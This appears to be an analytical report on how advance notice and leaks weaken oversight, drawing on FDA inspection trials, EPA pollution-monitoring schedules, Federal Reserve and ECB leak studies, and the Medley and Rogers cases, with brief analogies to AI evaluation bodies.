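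The first surprise inspection was scheduled for a Monday in January 2014, at a factory owned by the drug maker Ranbaxy. Agrawal feared that the date had leaked and moved the visit to Sunday. The two investigators found dozens of workers preparing documents for the next day's inspection. The workers were backdating training records and cleaning logs, and a notebook on one desk listed the papers they still had to forge.

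Under the programme, the share of inspections that led to the FDA's most serious finding rose by almost 60%. For scale, 13% of all the FDA's drug inspections in the 2019 financial year ended with that finding, and a 60% rise from that level would bring the share to about 21%. However, this is a before-and-after comparison, and the companies also stopped organising golf outings and trips to the Taj Mahal for investigators. Investigators might have been stricter without the outings even if the factories had still known the date. The FDA ended the programme in July 2015 without giving a reason, and later went back to advance notice for routine inspections.

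The FDA began a better-designed trial in March 2022. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) describes a plan for about 250 unannounced and 250 preannounced inspections in India and China. Factories get at most 72 hours' notice of an "unannounced" inspection, and sometimes less than one hour, compared with at least eight weeks for a preannounced one. By May 2024, the FDA had started 142 inspections, 110 of them unannounced. It planned to compare costs, time and findings, but officials expected the final evaluation to take several years.

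Differences in the number and strictness of investigators could distort the trial's results. For safety, the FDA sends two investigators to each unannounced inspection, whereas one person used to carry out most of its inspections. If preannounced inspections mostly have one investigator, any extra findings from unannounced inspections could be due to the second investigator. Pharma Manufacturing reports that members of Congress found "tremendous variation in inspection outcomes" in the FDA's foreign programme. A few strict investigators in one group could easily produce a difference unrelated to notice.

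In January 2025, the FDA was still evaluating interim results from the trial. That May, it announced that it would make more use of unannounced inspections abroad. It argued that foreign companies should face the same scrutiny as American ones, an argument that doesn't depend on the trial's results.

Research published in 2025 has been used to support the change, but it cannot show how much advance notice contributes to quality problems, because it compares factories in different countries, which differ in too many other ways. In testimony to the US Senate, Ball (2025) described the study, which compared serious adverse events from comparable generic drugs made in different countries. A co-author, John Gray, told the Kelley School of Business that a key issue was that the FDA arranges overseas inspections in advance, which may let manufacturers hide problems. He also said that older drugs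 drove the results, and that fierce price competition might be lowering their quality.

Giving notice can also help the inspector. In a six-month test, the FDA asked for records before 104 foreign inspections. Pink Sheet's *FDA Pilot Finds That Advance Records Yield More Inspection Findings* reports that investigators who had seen records in advance found more problems but did not finish sooner. The FDA already announced most foreign inspections, so the requests probably told factories little they would not have learned anyway. An AI evaluator faces a harder choice if asking a developer for documents would reveal a visit that was meant to be a surprise.

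### Air pollution on days when nobody measures it

The most convincing evidence on advance notice comes from air pollution monitoring, where the sampling schedule is public and satellites can measure pollution on the other days. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits particles in the air. To save money, it lets many monitoring sites sample only one day in six, and it publishes the whole year's dates in advance. If a county's readings are too high, its factories face stricter permits and its government can lose federal money for roads.

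Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite images from 2001 to 2013 to estimate particle pollution around 1,193 of these sites. Pollution was 1.6% higher on days without monitoring than on days with it, which is about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Weather and business don't run on a six-day cycle, so it is hard to think of a cause other than the monitoring schedule.

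Zou found no gap where nobody had a reason to cheat, either around sites that measured every day or around monitors for pollutants with no legal limit. When the EPA retired a site, the gap around it closed, even though the six-day calendar continued elsewhere. After a retirement, the air got dirtier mainly on the former monitoring days. This suggests that people had been cutting pollution on those days, not just moving it to the day after.

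The gap was much larger than average in the places where the reading mattered most. When a county's fine-particle level in the previous month was above the annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre, the gap was more than 7%. When recent pollution was far below the limit, there was no gap. Suppose a 7% gap lasted all year and ground-level pollution moved in line with the satellite's measure. A county whose monitors showed an average of 14.5 would pass, although its true average over all six days of the cycle would be about 15.3.

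Some of the counter-moves came from local governments, which can issue public warnings asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou found that they were about 10% more likely to start a warning on a monitoring day. The increase accounts for only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so there must have been other methods. Large gaps were more common in counties with many wood product makers, whose plants often run well below capacity and can presumably shift work between days. Power stations that run around the clock can't do this as easily.

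The satellite measurements are too crude to show who cut their emissions, because the satellite passes over at about 10:30 in the morning and measures the whole column of air above a square ten kilometres wide. The polluters also knew the dates lawfully and with certainty. A leaked date might be wrong or arrive too late to use, and the response to it would probably be weaker.

More frequent monitoring seems to help. Around sites that took samples every third day, the gap was below 0.3% and statistically indistinguishable from zero. An old EPA estimate put the cost of a site that measures every day at about $41,000 a year, compared with $21,000 for one that measures every sixth day. A random schedule might be cheaper, but Zou doubted that a schedule drawn up at the start of the year would stay hidden from local polluters, because there were signs that local governments were helping them.

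Random inspections can also miss the worst offenders. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2014) describes a field experiment in India in which some factories received extra, randomly assigned inspections. Inspectors using their own judgement were more likely to target extreme polluters, and the average random inspection cost plants only about half as much as the average discretionary one. An oversight body that chooses its targets at random makes them harder to guess but makes less use of what its inspectors know.

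Polluters have even less to fear if their local allies run the monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou checked whether monitors were more likely to be off on days when local governments had issued a pollution alert. One in Jersey City took 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors nationwide, they found clusters with a similar pattern in 14 metropolitan areas. Nobody needed to know when the EPA would look, because a forecast of dirty air showed which days to miss. An evaluator that relies on a developer's own logs has the same weakness.

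### Hospitals and the effect of being watched

Many hospitals seek accreditation, in which outside inspectors check them against a set of standards. A systematic review, *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, covers 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a benefit, five reported none, and no study found that accreditation did harm overall. Some studies found that fewer patients died in hospitals that complied well with the standards than in those that complied badly, while others found no such link. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of advance notice, because a well-run hospital may both meet the standards and have fewer deaths whether or not it knows when the inspectors are coming.

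A researcher could instead compare patients admitted during a surprise visit with patients admitted to the same hospital in the weeks around it. But if the hospital had no warning, any difference would reflect the effect of being watched, not of advance notice. Staff can take more care once they see the inspectors. If they do, the oversight body won't learn how the hospital behaves on an ordinary day, even if nobody leaked the date of the visit. An AI evaluator can avoid some of this problem if it can test a model without the developer noticing.

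### When a surprise inspection has leaked

The FDA's trials and Zou's pollution study compare behaviour under different degrees of notice, and the pollution study shows convincingly that overseen parties act on what they know. None of them can show how often an overseen party learns something that the overseer meant to keep secret. Undetected leaks also distort the comparison between announced and unannounced inspections. If Agrawal had arrived on Monday as planned, the Ranbaxy visit would have been recorded as unannounced, and the investigators might have found the paperwork in perfect order.

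Suppose that announced inspections find serious problems 15% of the time and that truly secret ones would find them 25% of the time. If 40% of the supposedly secret inspections leak, the supposedly secret group as a whole will find problems 21% of the time. An analyst would see a difference of six percentage points and could conclude that notice matters less than it does. The same difference could appear without any leaks if secrecy had a smaller effect. Inspecting more factories would make the estimate more precise, but the analyst still would not know which explanation was right.

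The FDA could separate the two by deliberately repeating what Agrawal once did out of worry. It could enter a date for each surprise inspection in its internal system, then send a random half of the teams two days early without telling the office. If the early teams found many more problems than those that arrived on the recorded date, the dates would almost certainly be leaking.

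## Statistical evidence of leaks from central banks

A monetary policy committee sets a country's main short-term interest rate, which affects the price of almost everything traded in financial markets. Trading on a leaked decision can therefore move prices before the announcement, even if nobody admits to the leak.

Because prices move for many reasons other than leaks, economists have looked for movements that follow only the committee's calendar, for signs of meetings between officials and bankers, and for the effects of anonymous press stories.

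### Stock returns between Federal Reserve meetings

The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC) of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, sets US interest rates and holds eight scheduled meetings a year. Nineteen officials take part, 12 of whom vote. In *Stock Returns over the FOMC Cycle*, Cieslak, Morse and Vissing-Jorgensen (2018) measured how much more American stocks earned than short-term government debt in the weeks between those meetings from 1994 to 2016. They numbered the weeks from each meeting, starting week 0 on the day before the announcement.

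| Week after the meeting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average excess return on stocks | 0.57% | −0.18% | 0.33% | −0.18% | 0.46% | −0.09% | 0.60% |

Stocks earned an average of 0.12 percentage points more per day in even weeks than in odd weeks. An investor who held stocks only in even weeks would have turned $1 into $15.22 over the 23 years, compared with $7.68 from holding them throughout. An investor who held them only in odd weeks would have lost about half the money.

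The Fed's internal debates follow a similar two-week rhythm. Each of its 12 regional banks must send the Board of Governors a request about one of the Fed's lending rates at least every two weeks, and the governors meet to discuss the requests and the economy. Between September 1982 and 1993, the Fed made 62 of its 93 rate changes between scheduled meetings, a disproportionate share of them in even weeks. It made only seven such changes from 1994 to 2016, six of them in even weeks. Cieslak and colleagues also found that stocks did unusually well in even weeks only in the five trading days after a governors' meeting.

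The pattern hardly changed when the three researchers allowed for the Fed's publications and its officials' speeches, which could have given investors the news openly. The gains in week 0 came before the announcement, during the *blackout period*, a fixed time around a decision when members of the deciding body may not discuss it with outsiders. Cieslak and colleagues concluded that the news reached investors informally, through background conversations with reporters and private contacts with the financial industry. Leaks came up in about a third of the committee's transcripts from 1994 to 2011.

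They reached this conclusion largely by elimination. They list eight cases in which the contents of governors' discussions reached the press or investor newsletters, along with several leaks from the full committee. Those leaks are far too few to have moved the market every other week for 23 years, so either most of the informal contacts left no trace or something else contributed to the pattern.

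The news would also have to be better than expected on average, which is unusual. If good and bad news leaked equally often, prices would move more in even weeks, but the average return would be no higher. Cieslak and colleagues' explanation is that the Fed repeatedly proved more willing to support the economy than investors had expected. About half of the even-week gains were rebounds after the market had fallen.

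Expected interest rates fell by less than a hundredth of a percentage point on an average even-week day, much too little to explain the rise in stocks. Most of the rise seems to have come from investors becoming less afraid of a bad outcome. The three researchers used option prices to estimate the extra return that investors demand for the risk of holding stocks, and attributed about 0.09 of the 0.12 percentage points to a fall in that extra return. If the Fed was leaking, it was mostly leaking reassurance that it would act if things got worse, rather than the next interest rate.

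### Rival explanations and later tests

Cieslak and colleagues checked whether other regular events might produce a two-week rhythm. They looked at 20,850 releases of economic data, companies' earnings announcements and the two-week periods over which banks must hold reserves, and none made much difference.

Investors might also demand a higher return for holding stocks when news from the Fed is due. The three researchers at first favoured this explanation but later rejected it, partly because stock prices were no more volatile in even weeks. That also counts slightly against the leak explanation, since important news usually makes prices jump. But stock prices typically moved by about 1.2% a day in this period, so news that moved them by a tenth of that could easily go unnoticed.

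*Informal Central Bank Communication* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) describes further evidence from the governors' calendars. On even-week days when a governor met or called the president of a regional bank, stocks returned 0.15 percentage points more than on other even-week days. The conversations may not have caused the gains, because officials tend to talk more when markets are in trouble, and markets often rebound afterwards. However, *Central Banking with Many Voices* (Vissing-Jorgensen, 2020) reports hourly data in which the gains came after the conversations had started, which makes that explanation less likely.

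Anyone who searches through enough past prices will find some pattern by chance, so the best test is whether the pattern continues in new data. The first draft of the paper used data up to 2013, and the pattern was even stronger from 2014 to 2016, although three years is a short period for such a test. *Changing Patterns over the FOMC Cycle*, a student thesis, found no such pattern from 2017 to 2022. It linked the change to the timing of governors' meetings and the direction of interest rates.

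The disappearance of the pattern does not show that leaks stopped. The Fed raised rates in several of those years, and leaks of unwelcome news would have lowered returns. Traders may also have read the paper and started buying earlier, or the original pattern may have been partly luck. Research summarised by Quantpedia, a website about trading strategies, links the size of the pattern to how uncertain investors are, but the thesis found that falls in uncertainty did not explain it.

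*The Effect of the Federal Reserve on the Stock Market* (Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2026), a survey of the field, still treats the pattern as one of three central findings about the Fed's influence on stocks, and concludes that communication outside the official announcements is important. Vissing-Jorgensen helped discover the pattern, so this assessment is not independent. There is fairly strong evidence that stocks responded to something in the Fed's two-week cycle before 2017, but much weaker evidence that leaks by officials caused the response.

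### Taxi rides between the New York Fed and the banks

Finer (2018), in *What Insights Do Taxi Rides Offer into Federal Reserve Leakage?*, looked for meetings at which officials could have leaked information in person. He used records of New York's yellow taxi rides, which the city's taxi regulator publishes with precise locations but without passengers' names. According to Chicago Booth's *How NYC taxi ride data suggest cozy relationship between big banks*, he analysed more than 500 million rides on working days from 2009 to 2014.

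Finer treated taxi rides between the area around the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the areas around large commercial banks as signs of meetings at those institutions. If a taxi from near the Fed and a taxi from near a bank dropped off passengers at the same place at almost the same time, he counted this as a sign of a meeting elsewhere, perhaps over lunch.

The Fed's blackout ended at midnight on the day after an announcement. Chicago Booth Review reports that between 1 and 3 a.m. that night, there were 0.38 more rides than normal from the banks to the Fed, an increase of 94%. Lunchtime coincidences were also more common from about the day before an announcement until a week after it. Between noon and 2 p.m. on the day after an announcement, while the blackout still applied, there were 0.24 more than normal, an increase of 81%.

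The percentages are large because there are usually very few rides. The late-night increase comes to about three extra rides a year, over eight meetings. Finer regards his figures as a lower limit, since people also travel by subway, by private car and on foot.

None of this shows that anyone leaked information. The passengers were anonymous, and some probably worked in other offices nearby. The New York Fed also supervises banks and deals with them in the bond market, so its staff have many lawful reasons to meet bankers. Finer told Chicago Booth that the meetings could have been social, and he wrote in ProMarket that taxi data cannot provide direct evidence of leakage, only of opportunities for information to flow. The decision was already public by the time of the late-night rides, so any leak then would have had to be about the reasons for it or what the committee might do next. Lunches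 on the day before an announcement would be more worrying, if they really were between officials and bankers.

Finer later worked with three finance researchers, and their interpretation changed. In a 2019 draft of *When Bankers Go to Hail*, they still stressed the opportunities for Fed information to reach the markets. In the final version (Bradley, Finer and colleagues, 2024), they again found more contact immediately after the blackout ended, and they found that stocks tended to do worse after periods with many rides, particularly around the Fed's public announcements. They suggest that Fed officials who privately have bad news about the economy seek out bankers to gather information, which would mean the officials were mainly asking questions at these meetings.

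The timing of the losses supports their reading, since much of the fall in prices came around the public announcements. If bankers had learned the bad news at the meetings and sold their stocks, prices should have fallen straight away. The bankers therefore either learned little or traded too little on it to move the market.

But the officials may have revealed something just by asking for meetings. The 2019 draft reports that a strategy of holding stocks only when there had been few rides between the Fed and the banks earned 50% more return for its risk than the market. Someone who could count the rides in time would have had a clue that the Fed was worried, even if no official broke a confidence. An AI evaluator's visitor log or travel bookings could reveal its concerns in the same way.

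### The 368 leaks from the euro area

*The Economics of Public Policy Leaks* (Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder, 2023) studies leaks published in news stories, whereas Cieslak, Finer and their co-authors had to infer that information might have leaked. Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder searched the archives of three news agencies for stories in which anonymous insiders at the European Central Bank (ECB) or the euro area's national central banks disclosed confidential information about monetary policy. They found 368 between 2002 and 2021. In 2019, the peak year, there were more than four for each policy meeting.

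The agencies record the minute at which each story appears, so Ehrmann and colleagues could measure how much expected interest rates moved from five minutes before a leak to 30 minutes after it. The movements were 60–95% larger than in 5,000 comparison periods without a leak, and 15–30% larger than the average movement after a public statement by a member of the ECB's Governing Council, the committee that sets interest rates.

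Traders would usually have done better to ignore the leaks. The average leak before a meeting did not move expected rates closer to the council's eventual decision, whereas public statements by council members tended to. Leaks often pushed rates against their recent trend, and leaks shortly after a meeting tended to weaken the effect of the official announcement.

Ehrmann and colleagues infer that many of the leakers held minority views and were trying to change the decision or undermine it afterwards. They also doubt that the ECB planted most of the stories, because its policymakers' public statements systematically pushed the market in the opposite direction from the leaks. The inference about minority views is less certain because the researchers don't know who the leakers were, and journalists may prefer stories about disagreement to stories about consensus.

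Some of the leaks came during the ECB's quiet period, the blackout before a meeting when its rules restrict policymakers' contacts with the media. A quiet period may help a leaker, because colleagues who follow the rules cannot reply publicly. Ehrmann and colleagues found that leaks moved the market less when policymakers had said more under their own names beforehand. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a committee should explain its thinking before the quiet period begins.

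The study covers only leaks that reached a news agency. If an official told one bank about a decision and the bank kept it secret, that leak would not be among the 368. The finding that leaks are mostly poor predictions therefore doesn't apply to private tips, which an informant may have much less reason to distort.

### Leaking as a prisoner's dilemma

Ehrmann, Gnan and Rieder (2023) reported in *Anonymous Eurosystem leaks* that leaks from the euro area were more frequent when policymakers were likely to disagree. In *Central Banking with Many Voices*, Vissing-Jorgensen offers an explanation based on the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but both end up worse off if they both act selfishly than if neither does.

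Suppose a hawk, who favours high interest rates, and a dove, who favours low ones, will set the rate together at their next meeting. The hawk wants 4% and the dove wants 3%. Each person's loss is 100 times the squared difference, in percentage points, between the rate they set together and the rate that person wants. If neither leaks, they choose the average, 3.5%.

Before the meeting, either member can leak confidential information about both members' preferences. By choosing what to reveal, a leaker can shift the market's belief about their average preference by up to half a point. But after a leak, surprising the market makes the central bank look erratic, so both members lose a further 100 times the square of the distance between the rate they set and the average the market was led to expect. To minimise their combined losses, they set a rate halfway between their true average preference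 and the market's belief.

Finally, suppose that economic news arriving before the meeting typically moves each member's preferred rate by 0.2 points in either direction (the standard deviation), independently of the other's. Vissing-Jorgensen's formulas then give these expected losses:

| | Dove keeps quiet | Dove leaks |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk keeps quiet** | Both lose 27 | Hawk loses 65.5, dove loses 15.5 |
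| **Hawk leaks** | Hawk loses 15.5, dove loses 65.5 | Both lose 28 |

If only the hawk leaks, the market comes to expect 4% and the two settle on about 3.75%. The hawk loses 6.25 because the rate is a quarter of a point too low, another 6.25 because it surprises the market, and 3 because of the uncertain news. The total is 15.5, which is much better than losing 27. Each has even more reason to leak if the other is going to.

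So both members leak, and their distortions cancel out. The expected rate is 3.5% again, but the committee is less free to respond to news. If the news raises both members' preferred rates by 0.2 points, they will set 3.6% instead of the 3.7% they would have set if nobody had leaked.

The dilemma arises only if the members' disagreement is large relative to the amount of news still to come, and if leakers can distort the market's beliefs enough. If they could reveal only the whole truth, neither member would want to leak, because the truth would affect the decision at the meeting anyway. When disagreement is mild, a committee can sustain silence. The temptation to leak grows as the meeting approaches and less news remains, which may help explain why so many of the ECB leaks came close to meetings.

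In this example, the leaks make each member lose only one point. Vissing-Jorgensen left out the damage to the bank's reputation and to its deliberations, which she considers potentially just as important. Members who expect a colleague to leak may stop speaking freely, as the experts in Fehrler and Hahn's experiment did. She also points out that the two sides may not be evenly matched, since one might be better at distorting the market's beliefs or more willing to break the rules, and the first leak might be hard to correct.

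Much the same could happen on an AI oversight panel that dislikes disappointing public expectations. A member who opposes delaying a model might tell the developer that the panel is leaning towards approval. If the developer then announced a launch date, the other members would find it more awkward to order a delay. If the developer kept the tip to itself, the leak would create no public expectation and could do harm only in other ways, such as by helping the developer lobby.

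### Whether leaks tie a committee's hands

The ECB results seem to contradict Vissing-Jorgensen's claim that leaks reduce a committee's flexibility. Part of her evidence comes from 114 Fed documents from 1948 to 2013 that discuss leaks. In some of them, senior officials complained that a leak had narrowed their options. She also notes that after the Fed began announcing its rate changes in 1994, the share it made between scheduled meetings fell from two-thirds to 11%. Officials may have been reluctant to announce a change they might soon have to reverse. But the 1994 evidence is about official announcements, and she assumes that leaks have a similar effect.

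Ehrmann and colleagues conclude that leaks usually do not reduce the Governing Council's flexibility. If leaks had forced the council to do what the market expected, they would have looked like good predictions of its decisions, and on average they did not. This is better evidence than the complaints of officials who may have been angry about a particular leak. Because the result is an average, a few leaks could still have constrained the council.

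The test could also miss the loss that Vissing-Jorgensen has in mind. In her model, when both sides leak, the decision doesn't move towards either side's version of events, but the committee loses some of its ability to respond to late news. Researchers could measure this loss by comparing how strongly committees react to new inflation or employment figures with and without a leak since the last meeting. If the reactions were equally strong, that would weaken her argument about flexibility.

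It also matters who leaks. Cieslak and colleagues describe senior Fed officials regularly briefing favoured reporters and investors, while most of the ECB leaks seem to have come from dissenters. A briefing from senior officials may predict a decision well without forcing anyone to make it. Such briefings can also reach a smaller audience. One specialist central bank newsletter that Vissing-Jorgensen tried to buy cost $120,000 a year.

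For the typical public leak by a dissenter, the ECB evidence is more convincing, and strong lock-in looks unlikely. But leaks can affect how a committee works even when they change no decisions. In *Informal Central Bank Communication*, Vissing-Jorgensen cites a 2014 Reuters report that the ECB's president, Mario Draghi, had cut back on circulating papers before meetings, apparently for fear of leaks. His successor, Christine Lagarde, spent more time building consensus and began sending out proposals up to a week in advance. This gave potential leakers more time, but the number of leaks fell in 2020 and 2021. This fits the idea that people leak less when they feel their colleagues have listened to them, although the pandemic began around the same time and changed how everyone worked.

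## Known leaks from the Federal Reserve and the rules against them

Price movements can suggest that somebody is leaking, but they can't show who. Two recent investigations at the Fed identified individuals. The president of one of its regional banks resigned in 2017 over a telephone call, and in July 2026 a judge sentenced a former adviser to prison for lying to investigators. In both cases, investigators explained much less than they had set out to.

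### The Medley leak

At its meeting of 12–13 September 2012, the FOMC approved a third round of bond purchases to support the economy. The Fed planned to publish the minutes on 4 October. On 3 October, Medley Global Advisors, which sold research on government policy to hedge funds and other investors, sent clients a report by its analyst Regina Schleiger. According to ProPublica's *Leak at Federal Reserve Revealed Confidential Bond Buying Details*, Schleiger wrote that the minutes would reveal an intense debate. She also wrote that the Fed would probably keep buying long-term government bonds after December, which was correct but not in the minutes. She even knew that the staff had worked past midnight on the final draft of the policy options.

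The day before, Schleiger had spoken by phone to Jeffrey Lacker, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond. The Intercept's *A Federal Reserve Bank Ignored Insider Trading Investigation When Reappointing Its President* (2017) reports that she described the committee's discussion of buying $45 billion of government bonds a month. In his resignation statement, which Naked Capitalism printed at length, Lacker wrote that she had raised "an important non-public detail about one of the policy options". He let the interview continue, though he admitted that he should have declined to comment and perhaps ended the call. When he saw the detail in Medley's report, he realised that she could have taken his response as confirmation.

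Suppose an analyst is 50% sure of a detail and mentions it to an official. If the detail is wrong, the official lets it pass only 30% of the time, and otherwise corrects it or sounds puzzled. If it is right, the official lets it pass 90% of the time. When the official lets it pass, the analyst can be 75% sure it is right. Declining to comment prevents this leak only if officials also decline when the detail is wrong. If they deny false rumours but refuse to discuss true ones, analysts can treat a refusal as confirmation. An AI evaluator faces the same problem when a developer casually asks whether next month's tests will cover biology.

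Lacker also failed to tell the Fed that Schleiger had confidential information, although its rules required him to. If he had reported it at once, the Fed would have had a day to react. It could have published the minutes early, as it did in April 2013 after an employee accidentally emailed a different set of minutes to 154 people the day before their scheduled release. That would have reduced the head start Medley's clients had on the minutes, but not their head start on the plan for December.

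Later in October 2012, the Fed's chairman, Ben Bernanke, told the committee that the disclosure was probably unintentional, according to Fox Business' *Possible Fed Leaks Prompted Warning From Bernanke in 2012*. The Fed's general counsel, Scott Alvarez, and the committee's secretary, William English, led an internal review that included a questionnaire and interviews with 60 employees. When Lacker resigned, Crutsinger and Rugaber of the Associated Press reported that he had not disclosed that Schleiger had confidential information.

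The review ended in March 2013 without finding a leaker. The Fed later told Congress that any disclosures appeared "unintentional or careless", according to Fox Business' *Fed review finds no evidence of deliberate leaks from interest-rate policy meeting*. The review also concluded that much of Medley's information had already appeared in a Wall Street Journal article, although ProPublica found the article less detailed than Medley's report. Pacific Standard's *Who's Leaking Confidential Information From the Federal Reserve?* noted that the Fed's summary omitted how many people had been in contact with Schleiger during the most important period, the three weeks between the September meeting and her report.

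The Fed's inspector general, an independent watchdog, had begun a separate investigation after a tip in February 2013. Bloomberg's *New Fed Documents Raise Questions Over How 2012 Leak Was Handled* reports that the Fed refused to give the watchdog the internal review's final report, saying the report contained committee information the watchdog was not entitled to see. Alvarez and English said they had cooperated fully. The inspector general closed the case in December 2014 and reopened it three months later, after the Fed received an anonymous letter. Federal prosecutors and the regulator of derivatives markets also investigated.

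Lacker told investigators in 2015 what he had left out in 2012. He resigned on 4 April 2017, and his lawyer said he would face no charges. On the same day, the inspector general announced that the investigation was ending (Bialek (2017), in *Statement From Mark Bialek*). After four and a half years, the investigators had found someone who might have confirmed the information, but they had not found who first gave it to Schleiger.

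Medley's clients were investors, so this was not a leak to a party the Fed oversees. The accidental email of April 2013 comes closer, because its 154 recipients included banks and trade groups. But the email was about monetary policy, so although it might have helped a bank trade, it would not have helped one prepare for an inspection.

### The Rogers case

John Harold Rogers, an economist, was a senior adviser in the Fed's Division of International Finance from 2010 to 2021. In January 2025, federal authorities arrested him and charged him with conspiring to steal trade secrets for China and with lying to investigators. In *Former Senior Adviser for the Federal Reserve Indicted*, the Justice Department alleged that Rogers asked for confidential data, governors' briefing books and information about the FOMC's deliberations and forthcoming announcements, and then passed information to Chinese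 intelligence officers. The officers allegedly posed as graduate students and met him in hotel rooms under the pretense of attending classes.

A jury in Washington acquitted him of the conspiracy charge on 3 February 2026 and convicted him of making a false statement, as Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Fed Adviser Found Not Guilty of Stealing Data for China* (2026) reported. In July, the judge sentenced him to 38 months in prison and a year of supervised release. Prosecutors had asked for 60 months in prison.

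*Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*, the sentencing announcement from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia, still describes the spying as fact and doesn't mention the acquittal. It says Rogers removed classification markings from documents before emailing them to his personal account and printed others to take to China. In February 2020, he answered "Never" when investigators from the inspector general's office asked whether he had ever shared restricted information outside the Board of Governors.

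If the conviction rests on that answer, as the announcement suggests, the jury must have been sure that Rogers had shared restricted information with someone. It was not sure that he had conspired to steal the Fed's secrets for China, a charge that required much more evidence about the recipient and the purpose than the false statement did. An oversight body that formally questions its staff about leaks may therefore be able to punish a lie even if it can't prove the whole scheme. The conspiracy charge also treated the Fed's information as something that can be stolen, a question that comes up again in the KPMG case.

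The alleged recipient was a foreign state, not a bank under the Fed's supervision. The Justice Department put China's holdings of US government debt at about $816 billion in October 2024, so advance knowledge of interest rates could have been very valuable. A holder that sold $10 billion of bonds just before a surprise lowered their price by 1% would avoid a loss of $100 million. The methods prosecutors described would work just as well for an informant helping an overseen company, although few companies could run an operation like a foreign intelligence service's.

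### Limits on who has the information

The Fed's main rules against leaks are in a collection of policies that includes the Federal Reserve's *FOMC Policy on External Communications of Committee Participants* (2026). The committee reaffirmed them in January 2026. They divide confidential information into three classes:

| Class | Typical contents | Who may see it at most regional banks |
|---|---|---|
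| I | Policy options, members' unpublished views, draft minutes | The president, the first vice president and seven others |
| II | Staff forecasts, reports on market operations | The president, the first vice president and 11 others |
| III | Meeting agendas, background data | No fixed number |

Some office staff also have access to the first two classes. The New York Fed, which trades on the committee's behalf, is exempt from the limits. Everyone on the lists must need the information for their work, pass a background check and take annual training. The Fed records the lists electronically and reviews them at least once a year.

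These limits address the first step in the Medley case, when somebody gave Schleiger a detail about a policy option, which would now be Class I information. Restricting access reduces the number of people who could leak and the number of suspects if someone does. If each person with access had a 1 in 1,000 chance of leaking at each meeting, the chance of at least one leak among 60 people, the number interviewed in the Medley review, would be about 6% per meeting and 38% over a year of eight meetings. With ten people, it would be about 1% and 8%. The Class I limits still give roughly 100 people at the regional banks outside New York access, not counting office staff or anyone at the Board of Governors.

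The lists also apply to the kind of document collection alleged in the Rogers case. If a colleague asks for a governor's briefing book without needing it, the holder is supposed to refuse. But this depends on colleagues questioning a senior adviser, which many people find awkward. The Fed also bars citizens of certain countries, including China, from seeing the information unless they are also American citizens, or are permanent residents who have declared that they will seek citizenship. That rule would not have stopped Rogers, who is an American citizen.

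Classification labels help careful people handle documents properly and make it harder for careless people to claim they didn't know the documents were restricted. They do little to stop someone who removes them. But if Rogers did remove the markings, this may have given investigators a reason to doubt that he had shared the documents by mistake.

In an older case, Robert Rough, a director of the New York Fed from 1982 to 1984, gave a brokerage information about decisions on the rate at which the Fed lends to banks. *The Fed's Reserve About Leaks* (Mihm, 2014) describes him as the first person convicted of leaking the Fed's financial secrets. In response, the Fed began withholding each regional Fed bank's recommendation from the directors of the others until it had announced its decision. A director could still leak their own bank's recommendation, but knew less about the likely decision.

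### Contact with outsiders

The Fed's blackout period begins on the second Saturday before a meeting and ends at midnight on the day after it. The Atlanta Fed's *Blackout Periods* lists the last one of 2026 as 28 November to 10 December. Each blackout therefore lasts 13 days, and the eight meetings a year bring the total to 104 days. During a blackout, committee participants may not give outsiders their views on the economy or monetary policy. Staff who know Class I information about the previous or coming meeting may not give outsiders their views on monetary policy either.

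The present blackout rule would not have covered Lacker's call. The September 2012 meeting ended on the 13th and the next began on 23 October, so the blackouts would have run until 14 September and again from 13 October. Schleiger called on 2 October, after the committee had made its decision but before it had published the minutes. A blackout would not have stopped the alleged meetings in Chinese hotel rooms either, since passing on the information was forbidden at any time. Leaks during the ECB's quiet period show that some insiders ignore such rules. A blackout mainly helps officials who want to keep a secret, because they can refuse every call without the refusal revealing anything.

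Outside the blackout, participants may not predict the committee's decisions or describe what colleagues said beyond what is in the published minutes. They should also avoid sharing their own views on monetary policy with anyone who could profit from them, unless they have already expressed those views publicly. They may still meet bankers and others privately to learn about the economy, but the Fed asks them to bring a press officer or another staff member "whenever practical".

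The request for a second person is the part most relevant to Lacker's call. A colleague listening in could have interrupted when Schleiger mentioned the policy option, and could have reported it afterwards if Lacker did not. The colleague's account might also have spared investigators years of uncertainty about what Lacker had said. But the request applies only "whenever practical", so a busy official can easily take a call alone, and someone who intends to leak, as prosecutors said Rogers did, won't include a colleague.

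### Trading limits, reporting and release to the press

Staff with access to any class of confidential information should not hold derivatives tied to short-term interest rates or bet on the committee's decisions, and should keep their spouses and young children from doing so. Those who know Class I information about the previous or coming meeting should not order securities trades during the blackout, with a few exceptions. They also should not sell most securities they have held for less than 45 days. The rules are stricter for the most senior people, who may not buy shares in individual companies and must give 45 days' notice of most trades.

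These limits are aimed at insiders who trade on secrets, which neither case clearly involved. In the Medley case, any profit would have gone to the firm or its clients. Prosecutors said that Rogers's rewards included university posts, and that a Chinese university paid him about $450,000 in 2023, two years after he left the Fed. Checking his brokerage statements while he worked there would not have revealed that payment.

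Anyone at the Fed who learns that someone may have broken the information rules must promptly tell the committee's secretariat. The secretary or general counsel must refer every material case, known or suspected, to the inspector general and request an investigation. In 2012, according to ProPublica, these two officials did a preliminary review, and the general counsel decided whether the case should go further. The new procedure should bring in the inspector general sooner, while memories and telephone records are fresh.

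It addresses the slow investigation of the Medley leak more than Lacker's failure to report the leak, because he already had a duty to report and ignored it. People who have made a mistake in a conversation have an obvious reason to keep quiet about it. In an interview with the inspector general's investigators, Rogers made the false statement that led to the only conviction, but he stayed at the Fed until the following year.

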